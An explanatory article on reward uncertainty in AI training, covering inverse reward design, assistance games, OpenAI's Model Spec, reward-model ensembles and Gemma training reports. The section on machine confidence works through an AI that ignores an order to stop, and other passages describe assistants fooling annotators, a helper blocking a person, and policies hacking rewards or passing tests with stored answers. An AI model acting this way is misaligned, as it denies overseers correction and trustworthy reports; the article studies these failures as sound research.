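Alice writes a reward that penalises price and layovers but forgets overnight flights. The assistant picks B, her favourite, so the reward looks right to her. IRD can infer only that B is best, which would be true whether or not she minded flying overnight. Her ranking of A and C would show whether she minds, but her written reward contains no evidence about that.

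The assistant can find this out by asking Alice to choose between two rewards that both ignore layovers. One counts only price, which makes A the best option. The other adds a $3 penalty for an overnight flight, which makes C the best. If Alice chooses the second, avoiding an overnight flight is probably worth more than $2 to her.

The robot looks for the question with the highest expected information gain:

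gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | r)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what Alice will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her true reward r, averaged over the posterior. Suppose an overnight flight costs Alice either $0 or $3, with equal probability, and β = 1. She would choose the price-only reward 88% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. The first term is then 0.98 bits and the second 0.68, so the question should give the robot 0.30 bits of information about r on average. Asking her to choose between A and B would give it none, because both fly overnight and Alice prefers B by the same margin in either case. Without the second term, the robot would favor questions on which Alice is undecided and answers more or less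 at random.

Offering Alice fewer options can teach the robot more. If she can write any reward, she reveals only her favourite behaviour. With five possible rewards, her answer has only five possible outcomes, while a series of comparisons between two rewards can establish any of 120 rankings. Mindermann and colleagues also tried questions in which Alice sets the weights of one or a few features while the algorithm fixes the others at informative values.

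They tested the method on a simulated Alice in a flight-shopping task and a small gridworld, asking 20 questions per run. After about five questions, small questions chosen at random led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary IRD. Questions chosen for information did better still, and their lead over random ones grew, probably because a random question seldom reduces the little uncertainty left late in a run.

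Questions about simple weighted sums were enough for the robot to infer a more complicated true reward that included interactions between features, but only because its candidate rewards included such interactions. When the candidates were all weighted sums, the posterior still narrowed, and the robot became confident and chose badly.

The simulated Alice made errors at exactly the rate the robot assumed, which no real designer would. The robot also can't ask about lava, because Alice still judges each reward by the behavior it produces in the training environment.

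### Choosing which comparisons to label

Every comparison in RLHF is also a question to a person, usually about two random samples from the language model. Gleave and Irving found that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random, but a group at Google DeepMind has since had much better results.

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had a small model, Gemini Nano, write 100 responses to each prompt and an algorithm pick two of them for comparison. Their reward model is an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input, z, and gives a different plausible reward function for each value of z. These functions work much like an ensemble, but training also pulls the network toward its random starting point, which keeps them from becoming too similar. Gleave and Irving had blamed their result on a lack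 of diversity.

The researchers compared two ways of using this uncertainty. Infomax picks the pair of responses whose predicted winner varies most across values of z. Double Thompson sampling draws a random value of z and takes the response that scores highest under it, then redraws z until a different response scores highest. The table uses two reward functions and invented scores to show why the choice matters.

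| Response | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| C | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| D | −4.0 | −1.0 |

Infomax selects C and D for comparison because one reward function gives C a 95% chance of winning and the other gives it 5%. For A against B, the chances are closer, at 62% and 38%. But both functions rate C and D as poor, so the answer would be informative without helping to find a good response. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B instead.

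In the experiments, double Thompson sampling needed far fewer comparisons than random sampling to reach high performance. It also beat infomax and the best method without an uncertainty estimate.

Three of the same researchers went further in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and its reward model together, updating both after every 64 comparisons. The reward model had a main scoring layer and 100 small additional networks. Each small network was paired with a random network that training never changes, so that the 100 networks keep disagreeing where data are scarce. These additions increased the number of parameters by less than 5%. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the algorithm selected for comparison the pair on which the 100 networks disagreed most about the winner.

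With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. At the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assumed, the difference is about seven and a half years of one person's full-time work. Choosing good questions accounts for only part of the gain. Updating the policy continuously, even with pairs chosen at random, was much better than ordinary RLHF, which collects all its comparisons from the original model.

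The selection rule was infomax, which had lost in 2024. It may have worked here because the policy kept improving and so wrote fewer poor responses for infomax to waste questions on. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Some of the gain may therefore come from not asking people to compare near-duplicates.

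Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons. To get that figure, they extend a curve for ordinary RLHF to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times the number of their training prompts. Both this figure and the tenfold one rest on experiments in which the rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula that the learner also assumed. People who disagree for reasons the reward model doesn't capture would probably reduce the saving. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) also reports faster learning from a small number of questions, but it mostly measured the accuracy of the reward model, and it too used a stand-in for human annotators.

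The DeepMind method uses uncertainty only to choose questions. It trains the policy on the main score with no penalty for disagreement, so it adopts the Berkeley idea of asking people but not the idea of acting cautiously.

### The assistance game

Raters answer these questions during training, but a user with an ambiguous request uses the finished model. Whether that model asks what the user means depends on what training rewarded.

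In an assistance game, a person H and an assistant R act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on parameters θ, which describe the person's goal, and only the person knows them. Both players try to maximise

J = average of Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ), summing over steps t

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, the two a_t are the players' actions, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The person can choose actions based on θ, while the assistant has only the history of what has happened. That history is evidence about θ, because a person with a different goal would have acted differently. The assistant can update its beliefs with Bayes' rule, using a model of the person's behaviour as IRD uses a model of the designer. Hadfield-Menell and others introduced the game in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, though Fern and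 colleagues had described a version two years earlier.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book "the usual restaurant", and two restaurants are equally likely. The right booking is worth 10, the wrong one 0, and having to answer a question lowers the total by 1. Booking at once is worth 5 on average, and asking first is worth 9. If the assistant were 95% sure, booking at once would be worth 9.5, so it should not ask. It should ask only when it is less than 90% sure. This threshold follows from the shared reward and the assistant's uncertainty, so nobody has to write a separate rule about when to ask.

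Standard RLHF for language models compares conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message. An annotator who compares a question with a confident booking sees the question's delay but not the better booking that would follow. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that this discourages assistants from asking questions or hedging. They add that RLHF rewards approval, so an assistant can increase its reward by fooling the annotator. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's actual goal, so a booking that only looks right gets no reward.

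### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier studies of assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals, because planning under uncertainty about the goal quickly becomes intractable. Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, built a version of Minecraft in which an assistant helps a person build a house. The grid measures 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, and more than 10^400 goals are possible. Only the person can see the goal. An action earns +1 if it brings the structure one block closer to the goal and −1 if it takes the structure further away.

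PPO, the standard algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks an assistant places are wrong, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The search requires the result and reward of each move, which here depend on the hidden goal. The network therefore has two extra outputs, one giving a probability for each block type at each location in the finished house and the other predicting the person's next action. The search uses these predictions to estimate the reward.

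The table shows results on houses that the assistants had not seen in training, with a program that imitates people in the human role.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | n/a |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best PPO variant was rewarded only for its own actions. The researchers point out that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since such an assistant gains by stopping the person from placing a block and placing it itself. AssistanceZero did just as well with search turned off after training, so its advantage does not come from extra computation during use.

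The accuracy of the assistant's beliefs depends on its model of the person, and the researchers compared eight such models. Two assumed that people pursue their reward more or less optimally, one of them with occasional random errors, much as IRD assumes of Alice. These two predicted real players' actions poorly, and they finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real players finished 42%. Models that only imitated recorded players predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. The most useful model combined imitation with planning, and the two optimising models produced the worst assistants. This raises a concern about the wider Berkeley approach, because a formula that describes a single choice fairly well can describe hundreds of choices in a row badly.

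The researchers also trained an assistant the way companies begin training chatbots, by having it predict human actions and then imitate an expert helper. With the best human model, this assistant built 2.9% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26.0%.

They then tested the assistants on 16 people, who each built one house five times: once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two blocks that it had misplaced, it would break the other wrong ones itself.

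The study is small, and it has no full RLHF baseline because it is unclear how an annotator would judge a single step to the left. The assistant could move, place blocks and break them, but it could not speak, so it never asked questions. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from what a person does, but it provides little evidence about whether the assistant would ask good questions.

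### From Minecraft to language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outline a way to train language models that treats chat messages as the moves of the game. Developers would collect a large set of descriptions of tasks people might want done. One language model would play a user with a given task, and the assistant would talk to it without seeing the description. At the end, another language model would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the simulated user, giving the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user would miss.

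Such an assistant would have reason to ask questions, because the judge scores the whole conversation. It would also gain less by deceiving the simulated user. But the judge's score is still a proxy reward, and the assistant could exploit the judge's errors.

Nobody appears to have published a full trial of the recipe. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) uses part of it, training assistants through simulated conversations to maximise a reward in which the cost of a question is a number that the developer can change. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the whole game to language models, but without any training. Their system, REVOIR, works out at each turn whether to ask:

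1. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and gives each one a weight according to how well it fits the conversation.
2. For each candidate question, the system draws one of these meanings, simulates the user's answer, updates the weights and estimates how good its best action would then be.
3. It subtracts the cost of asking and answering, and asks only if the result is better than acting now.

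This differs from active IRD, which chooses questions by how much information their answers carry. Alice's view of overnight flights was worth 0.30 bits, but if no flight this week leaves at night, knowing it would not improve the booking, so REVOIR would give that question a value of zero.

The researchers tested REVOIR on household tasks in which the assistant has to discover the user's preferences. It satisfied 56 to 59% of those preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also beat an assistant that always asked, by about six points. Language models played the users. REVOIR's own model of the user differed from the language model playing the user, which makes the test somewhat more realistic.

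REVOIR can also account for users who correct mistakes without being asked. In the restaurant example, suppose making a correction lowers the user's reward by 1, as answering a question does. Booking at once and letting the user correct any mistake is worth 9.5 on average, while asking first is worth 9. If a wrong booking also loses a deposit worth 4, booking at once falls to 7.5 and asking is better. REVOIR often found that asking had no advantage over acting and being corrected.

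According to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, most methods that train language models to ask questions reward each question by the quality of the responses that follow it. A question that does not lead to better responses earns no reward, so the model learns more than how to imitate the form of a clarifying question. But it does not keep a list of possible goals with probabilities, so any uncertainty about the goal is implicit in its weights. These methods also tend to assume that every question burdens the user equally, and some assume that the conversation ends with the assistant's first answer, so training never includes the user's corrections.

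Current models are not good at noticing their own uncertainty. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) had three vision-language models play a simple game in which a listener has to pick out the object a speaker describes. They told the models to ask for clarification when unsure, but the models often failed to recognise their uncertainty or to turn it into a suitable question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification as they reasoned more. Asking less would make sense if the extra reasoning had resolved their uncertainty, but REVOIR did better by asking where these models did not.

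An assistant can also leave uncertain decisions to the person. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) proposes a coding assistant that does not try to infer the person's goal. It trains on the longest continuation of the person's code to which a language model assigns a high enough probability. If the next three pieces of code have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95, and the one after has 0.3, the combined probability falls from 0.90 to 0.27 at the fourth. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant writes three pieces and stops, and the person makes the next decision. The person doesn't have to answer questions, but the assistant can only help when the next step is obvious.

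### Instructions as evidence in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, includes guidance similar to the Berkeley idea. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. Under the spec, the assistant should avoid such mistakes by considering which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and by asking clarifying questions as appropriate.

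OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 2026 revision, which goes further. The revision is founded on faithfulness to human intent and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. An instruction is then strong evidence about the goal but not the goal itself, much like Alice's reward in IRD. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how earlier conversations, stored memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people intend.

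The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Under the new version, the model should try to satisfy every reading of an ambiguous request and, if it can't, ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. Satisfying every reading resembles the worst-case planner's choice of a shortcut that is good under all the candidate rewards.

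The Spec also limits what the model may do with its inferences. It warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email they may regret, the model can mention that, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's later view as a decision the user has already made. An IRD robot has no such limit and acts on its posterior. The new version is looser in one respect, because users can now override the principle of controlling side effects, the problem Lavaland was built to study.

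The Spec contains no probabilities, and it leaves the model to judge how much weight to give a memory against an instruction. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring new training methods, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

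### When the machine becomes confident

Russell has argued that assistance games could form the core of a solution to controlling machines much more capable than people. The hope is that a machine unsure of the goal has its own reason to accept correction. Critics reply that this reason disappears as the machine learns more about the goal, a problem they call fully updated deference.

Suppose a robot is considering an action with value U to a person. Acting is worth the average of U, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets the person decide, and the person allows the action only when U is positive, the result is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never lower than either. If the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 6. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by deferring,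 because both choices are worth 10.

If the person instead makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 0.5, where p is the robot's probability that the action is good. Acting is worth more when p exceeds 0.95, the person's reliability, so the robot then stops deferring. At p = 0.99, it carries on even if the person orders it to stop. It counts the order as evidence and lowers its probability that the action is good to 84%, but carrying on is still worth 6.8.

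Defenders of the approach answer that a robot with accurate beliefs would be right to ignore the order, since 84 of every 100 such orders would be mistakes and the person would be better off if the robot ignored them. The danger is misplaced confidence. To keep the robot from becoming so confident, they propose that its designers give it a wide range of possible goals, allow for goals that change, and have it treat an order to stop as far more reliable evidence of what the person wants than ordinary behaviour. If people gave such orders wrongly only once in a thousand times, the robot above would put the chance that its action was good at 9% and stop.

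This helps, but it only moves the threshold. A robot that was 99.99% sure would ignore the more reliable order too. The robot also can't tell from its own posterior that the true goal is missing from its candidates. In the active IRD experiments, the robot that wrongly assumed a simple reward still grew confident. A mistaken model of the person can have a similar effect. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which keeps a Bayesian belief over goals while aiming for an assistant that accepts correction, notes that the belief after each action depends on the person's whole strategy, which determines how likely the action was under each goal. A robot that misreads the strategy can therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a correction. In the paper's running example, a person and a robot build one of two possible shapes from blocks, so it is easy to list every goal, which is not the case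 for a chatbot.

The other answer is to make deference a rule that does not depend on the robot's beliefs. OpenAI's new Spec does this. As Mowshowitz describes it, the model must support oversight, correction and shutdown, and should say so if it disagrees with a decision. In the example, a robot under such a rule would obey all 100 orders to stop, including the 84 mistaken ones, but it would also stop when its own beliefs were wrong. The rule no longer follows from the robot's uncertainty, however, so developers have to train the robot to follow it, using the same imperfect rewards they use for everything else.

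## Where the ideas came from and which released models use them

Scoring each response by the lowest reward in an ensemble has the same form as IRD's worst-case planner, but the researchers who brought such penalties to language models credit other sources. Developers who publicly describe their training mostly use other methods.

### What the papers cite

Coste and colleagues cite two optimisation textbooks for their lowest-score rule and research on offline reinforcement learning for their variance penalty. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour. They also draw on deep ensembles, a 2017 method that trains several neural networks and uses their disagreement to judge how far to trust a prediction.

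Offline reinforcement learning has a problem much like overoptimization. In one common approach, the system builds a model of its environment from the record and plans with that model. Where the record is thin, the model may wrongly predict that a harmful action turns out well, and planning tends to find such mistakes. MOPO, a 2020 method that Coste and colleagues cite, subtracts a penalty from the reward:

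r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is the uncertainty of the prediction about what follows action a in situation s. Coste and colleagues kept the form of MOPO's penalty but used it in RLHF for uncertainty about how good a response is. IRD also deals with uncertainty about the reward, so the result resembles IRD even though the formula came from MOPO.

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also say that recent offline learning methods inspired their penalty. They describe RLHF as a kind of offline learning because the reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons. Their ensemble consists of five small LoRA corrections to one reward model, with an extra training term that makes the corrections differ more from one another.

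*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) combines reward models differently, by averaging their weights. It builds on research into averaging networks to improve their performance on unfamiliar data, including earlier papers by Ramé.

None of these papers cites *Inverse Reward Design*, and neither do Eisenstein and colleagues.

| Paper | Cites IRD | Other work by IRD's authors in its references | Credited sources of the method |
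|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | No | Hadfield-Menell on misaligned objectives, Abbeel on learning from feedback | Offline reinforcement learning, deep ensembles, optimisation textbooks |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | No | None | Ensembles, research on underspecification |
| Ramé and colleagues | No | Hadfield-Menell on misaligned objectives, several papers by Dragan, two by Russell | Weight averaging |
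| Zhai and colleagues | No | Dragan on constrained RLHF, Abbeel on ensembles of language models | Offline reinforcement learning, deep ensembles |

Researchers often overlook relevant work, so a missing citation is weak evidence by itself. It is stronger evidence here because three of the four groups cited other papers by the same people. Coste et al. and Ramé et al. both cite a 2020 paper by Simon Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on what goes wrong when an objective leaves out things people care about. Ramé et al. also mention inverse reinforcement learning, but only to say that most recent work learns from preferences instead. These groups knew some of the Berkeley research and used it to describe the problem, but they found their solutions in other literatures.

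The dates also suggest that reward ensembles in RLHF did not originate with *Inverse Reward Design* (IRD). Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward models in their 2017 paper on human preferences, which appeared a few months before IRD. Ramé and colleagues trace reward ensembles in RLHF to that paper. For the KL penalty, they cite a 2017 method for fine-tuning sequence models conservatively, which also shows no obvious influence from IRD.

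Offline reinforcement learning also has ties to Berkeley, however. Sergey Levine, who co-wrote MOPO, is a Berkeley professor and has published with Dragan on learning what people want. The two lines of work may well have influenced each other there, though the reference lists aren't enough to tell. Such influence would be a much looser connection than one method descending from another.

### Berkeley researchers and language models

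The Berkeley group's best-documented influence is a warning about ensembles from Adam Gleave, whose doctorate Russell supervised. Eisenstein and colleagues credit Gleave and Irving with the hypothesis that shared pretraining makes the members of an ensemble too similar, and they tested it. Zhai and colleagues cite Gleave and Irving's paper as a reason for making their LoRA corrections differ more from one another.

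Dragan has worked on overoptimization, co-writing both the study in which Laidlaw and colleagues derived the chi-squared penalty and a 2023 paper on constrained RLHF, which limits how far training may push each of several reward models. After moving to MIT, Hadfield-Menell applied risk aversion to chatbot data. Russell co-wrote a 2023 paper on choosing which of several teachers to ask for feedback, and he and Dragan were among those who built AssistanceZero. In all these cases, researchers from Berkeley clearly built on their own earlier ideas, but none of the papers reports that a company trained a released model this way.

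Some researchers also went to the companies. Dragan joined Google DeepMind in 2024 to lead its work on AI safety and alignment. Rohin Shah, who worked on active IRD as a Berkeley student, had joined DeepMind a few years earlier. Google DeepMind also employs most of the researchers behind the averaged reward models and the separately pretrained ensembles, so an exchange of ideas is plausible, but there is little published evidence of one. Eisenstein and colleagues thank Dragan and twelve other people for discussions, without saying what they discussed.

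### Averaging the weights of reward models

Ramé and colleagues wanted the benefit of an ensemble while running only one model. Their method, weight-averaged reward models (WARM), starts from a single pretrained language model and trains several reward models from it on the same comparisons. The runs differ in data order, learning rate and a few other settings, and start from slightly different stages of the earlier fine-tuning. The researchers then average each parameter across the runs to get one network of the original size.

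Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces a useless network, because networks trained from different random starts store similar knowledge in different places. Averaging does work for networks that start as copies of one pretrained model and change only a little. Ramé and colleagues tested this by averaging pairs of reward models in various proportions. The averaged models predicted preferences on unfamiliar summaries better than the separate models did, by less than one percentage point.

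They also have a theoretical account of how averaging parameters differs from averaging scores. Suppose a reward model works in two stages, first detecting features of a response and then multiplying each by a weight. If k of M models have learned a certain feature, averaging the scores gives it k/M of its full influence. Averaging the parameters weakens the detector to k/M and the weight to k/M, so the feature keeps only

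(k/M)²

of its influence. With six models, a quirk that only one has learned keeps a sixth of its influence when the scores are averaged and one thirty-sixth in the merged network. A feature that all six have learned keeps its full influence either way.

This makes WARM good at removing individual errors, but it removes individual warnings just as well. In the three-response example from Coste's rules, A scored about 2 with all five models. Four models gave B about 3.5 and the fifth gave it −1. For C, four models gave 2 and the fifth 6.5. If each odd score comes from a feature that only the fifth model learned, the simplified theory gives these results:

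| Response | Average of the scores | Averaged parameters | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| B | 2.6 | 3.3 | −1.0 |
| C | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

WARM nearly eliminates the inflated score for C, which raises C's plain average. It also nearly eliminates the fifth model's low score for B, and so places B further above A than the plain average does. This is an improvement if the low score was a mistake. If it reflected a real fault in B, a cautious rule would have kept the policy away from B, and WARM would not.

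Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARM gives up the disagreement signal, which an ensemble could use to estimate uncertainty and limit drift. In its defense, they note that Eisenstein and colleagues found a simple average about as good as the cautious rules. But Eisenstein and colleagues also got about twice the benefit from separately pretrained models as from models that shared their pretraining. WARM can merge only models that share their pretraining, so it keeps whatever errors the pretraining introduced. Ramé and colleagues also expect WARM to reproduce any bias that all its members have, such as a preference for long summaries.

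### How well WARM worked

The researchers tested WARM on summaries of Reddit posts. The large language model PaLM-L labelled the comparisons in place of people. They trained ten small reward models and ranked them by accuracy on summaries unlike the training data. A policy trained on the average of the best six models produced a better summary than a policy trained on the best single model 79.4% of the time.

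PaLM-L also judged that contest, so the figure measures how well the policies learned PaLM-L's preferences. The result is still relevant to overoptimization, because the gold-model experiments also test how well a known judge's preferences are recovered. The comparison with ordinary ensembles is weaker, because the researchers gave the ensemble only two members to save computation. WARM with two models also beat that ensemble, but this doesn't show how WARM with six models compares with an ensemble of six.

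WARM handled noisy labels better than the ensemble did, which matters because human comparisons are noisy. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels, the merged network reproduced fewer of the wrong ones, and its advantage was largest on unfamiliar summaries. This fits the theory, because each run memorises different wrong labels and merging weakens what only one run has learned.

WARM still needed a KL penalty, but like Coste's cautious rules, it worked best with a smaller one than a single reward model needed. Merging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse in quality but did not raise peak quality, possibly because the extra four were the least accurate of the ten.

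In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) compare WARM with a related method. They start from a language model that has not yet learned from comparisons and make eight copies, or "experts", of some of its layers. They train the enlarged network on comparisons as a reward model, so that the experts can specialise, then merge the experts back into one network of ordinary size, with one general-purpose expert fixed at 75% of the total. On a 1.1-billion-parameter model, their method generally kept a higher gold score during reinforcement learning than three merged reward models or an ensemble of four under any of Coste's three rules. The reward models were barely usable, so the test is not very informative about good ones. On a standard set of comparisons about helpfulness, the ordinary reward model agreed with people 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the best version reached 57.6%.

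### The Gemma 3 recipe

Gemma is Google's family of models whose parameters anyone can download. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the clearest public evidence that developers train a released model on several merged reward models. After pretraining, Gemma 3 learns to imitate a larger model (distillation), then goes through reinforcement learning based on improved versions of WARM and the related methods BOND and WARP. BOND trains a policy to write directly what best-of-n sampling would have selected, and WARP averages the weights of policies.

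The rewards come from averaged reward models trained on human feedback, from running the model's code, and from checking its answers to mathematics problems against known correct ones. Google DeepMind says this variety supports helpfulness, mathematics, coding, reasoning, instruction-following and multilingual ability, while limiting harmful output.

Like the Berkeley proposals, the recipe learns from several kinds of evidence and reduces the influence of any single reward model's errors. But an averaged reward model returns one score with no estimate of uncertainty, so training treats confident and uncertain scores alike. The report also does not describe inferring one underlying reward from the different signals, as Jeon and colleagues proposed. It cites recent language model research, including DeepSeek's, for the code and mathematics rewards.

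The report doesn't measure how much the averaged reward models contributed. Gemma 3 scored 1338 in a public contest where people compare chatbots blind, and Gemma 2 scored 1220, a gap that means Gemma 3 would win about two-thirds of their matchups. But Google DeepMind changed the architecture, data, distillation and reinforcement learning between the two models, and its published ablations (experiments that change one component at a time) focus on architecture and vision.

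Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4's post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, apart from a mode in which the model reasons before answering. The section on post-training does not mention reward models. Google DeepMind has probably kept some version of Gemma 3's recipe, but the only evidence is the word "similar".

### Five scorers for translation

In Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the phrase "ensemble of reward models" has a different meaning. TranslateGemma is a version of Gemma 3 specialised for translation. Google trained it with five scorers:

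- MetricX, a network that predicts how many errors, weighted by severity, a professional would find in a translation.
- AutoMQM, a version of Gemma 3 that marks particular errors in the text.
- ChrF, a formula that measures overlap with a reference translation.
- A language model judge with instructions to penalise phrases that a native speaker would not write.
- A general reward model adapted from Gemma 3's training.

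Google rescales some of the scores to comparable ranges and adds them up. MetricX gives one score to the whole translation, while AutoMQM and the naturalness judge penalise the specific words at fault, so the model gets more precise feedback about what to change.

The scorers mostly measure different qualities. Penalising disagreement between accuracy and naturalness would make no sense, because an accurate translation may well sound unnatural. MetricX and AutoMQM, however, estimate much the same thing. If they give one translation 3 and 3, and another 5 and 1, both translations have a sum of 6 and an average of 3. The variance rule of Coste and colleagues, with λ = 0.5, would leave the first at 3 and cut the second to 1. Google describes no such penalty, so a translation that one scorer badly overrates can do as well as one that both rate as good.

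The results suggest mild overoptimization in places. TranslateGemma had better MetricX scores than Gemma 3 in all 55 language pairs. Professional translators found the 27-billion-parameter version clearly better in seven of the ten pairs they checked. It was about level in the two pairs with German as the target, although the MetricX score for English to German had improved from 1.63 to 1.19 (lower is better). From Japanese to English it was worse, because it mistranslated more names.

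The two evaluations used different texts, so the gap may have other causes. An automatic metric that Google had not used as a reward also improved on average, which suggests most of the gain was real. But MetricX scores were weak evidence of improvement, since Google had used MetricX to choose training examples, then as a reward, and finally to measure success.

### Rewards that a program can check

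Developers don't need a reward model for tasks with verifiable answers. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models from the software company JetBrains, one of which reasons before it answers. According to the report, JetBrains chose checkable rewards over RLHF because a program could verify every answer in its training set, so it did not have to train a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the learning signal.

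JetBrains restricted its reinforcement learning to problems where correctness was not in doubt, which is close to the opposite of the Berkeley approach to uncertainty. This works well for arithmetic, but it leaves out tasks such as writing a tactful letter to a landlord, for which nobody has a program that can recognise a good answer.

Even for code, a set of tests is a proxy reward, written with particular cases in mind. Suppose a developer wants a function that finds the median of a list, and tests it only on lists of odd length. A function that is right for odd lengths but wrong for even ones passes every test, and so does one that has stored the expected answers. The tests give no information about even lengths, just as Alice's terrain gave none about lava, but ordinary training on checkable rewards gives both functions the maximum reward. An IRD-style system would remain uncertain about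 the untested cases. Without one, developers have to write better tests or hide some of them from the model.

With the shift to checkable rewards, less of training depends on a model of human preferences, which reduces but does not eliminate the demand for better uncertainty estimates. Google DeepMind trained Gemma 3 with both checkable rewards and a model of human preferences, because helpfulness can't be checked against a correct answer.

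### Reward hacking in newer reward models

Many recent reward models are generative, which means that a language model writes out its verdict instead of returning only a number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a policy and its reward model each had 4 billion parameters. The researchers used a separate gold judge to give the policy Elo ratings. With a trained reward model that reasoned before giving its verdict, the policy's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the final policy would win about 15% of its contests against the version rated 803.

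By that point it also rated below a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reward model, which rated 542. Training the reward model had therefore raised the peak but led to a worse policy if optimization continued. Results were much better when the reward model answered without reasoning first. The policy using the trained reward model then peaked at 961, against 476 with the off-the-shelf one, and stayed ahead at every stage compared. Overoptimization therefore depends a good deal on details of the reward model, and more reasoning by the reward model did not prevent it.

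A developer who watched the gold rating could have stopped at 803. Real training has no gold rating, and Ramé and colleagues note that an unreliable reward model makes it hard to decide which version of a policy to keep. The developer needs another measure, such as fresh human judgements or tests aimed at a known fault. These can miss a fault that nobody anticipated, as OpenAI's did with sycophancy in GPT-4o.

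Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is not a reliable way to choose a reward model either. In a separate experiment, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports that the most accurate judge was not necessarily the best one to train a policy on. Ramé and colleagues found, on a smaller scale, that their second most accurate reward model selected better summaries than the most accurate one.

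Fu and Xue found that merging experts reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. With their method, the gold score still fell after its peak but stayed well above the score from an ordinary reward model. When they cut the general-purpose expert's share from 75% to 10%, the proxy score climbed late in training while the gold score dropped. Merging helps with errors that differ between experts, but the policy can still exploit the errors they share.

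### What the public documents leave open

The table sets out what the four technical reports disclose about rewards.

| Model | Released | Rewards described | Penalty for uncertainty described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | Averaged reward models, code execution, known mathematical answers | No |
| TranslateGemma | 2026 | Sum of five scorers | No |
| Mellum 2 | 2026 | Checks by a program | No |
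| Gemma 4 | 2026 | None named; training "similar" to Gemma 3's | No |

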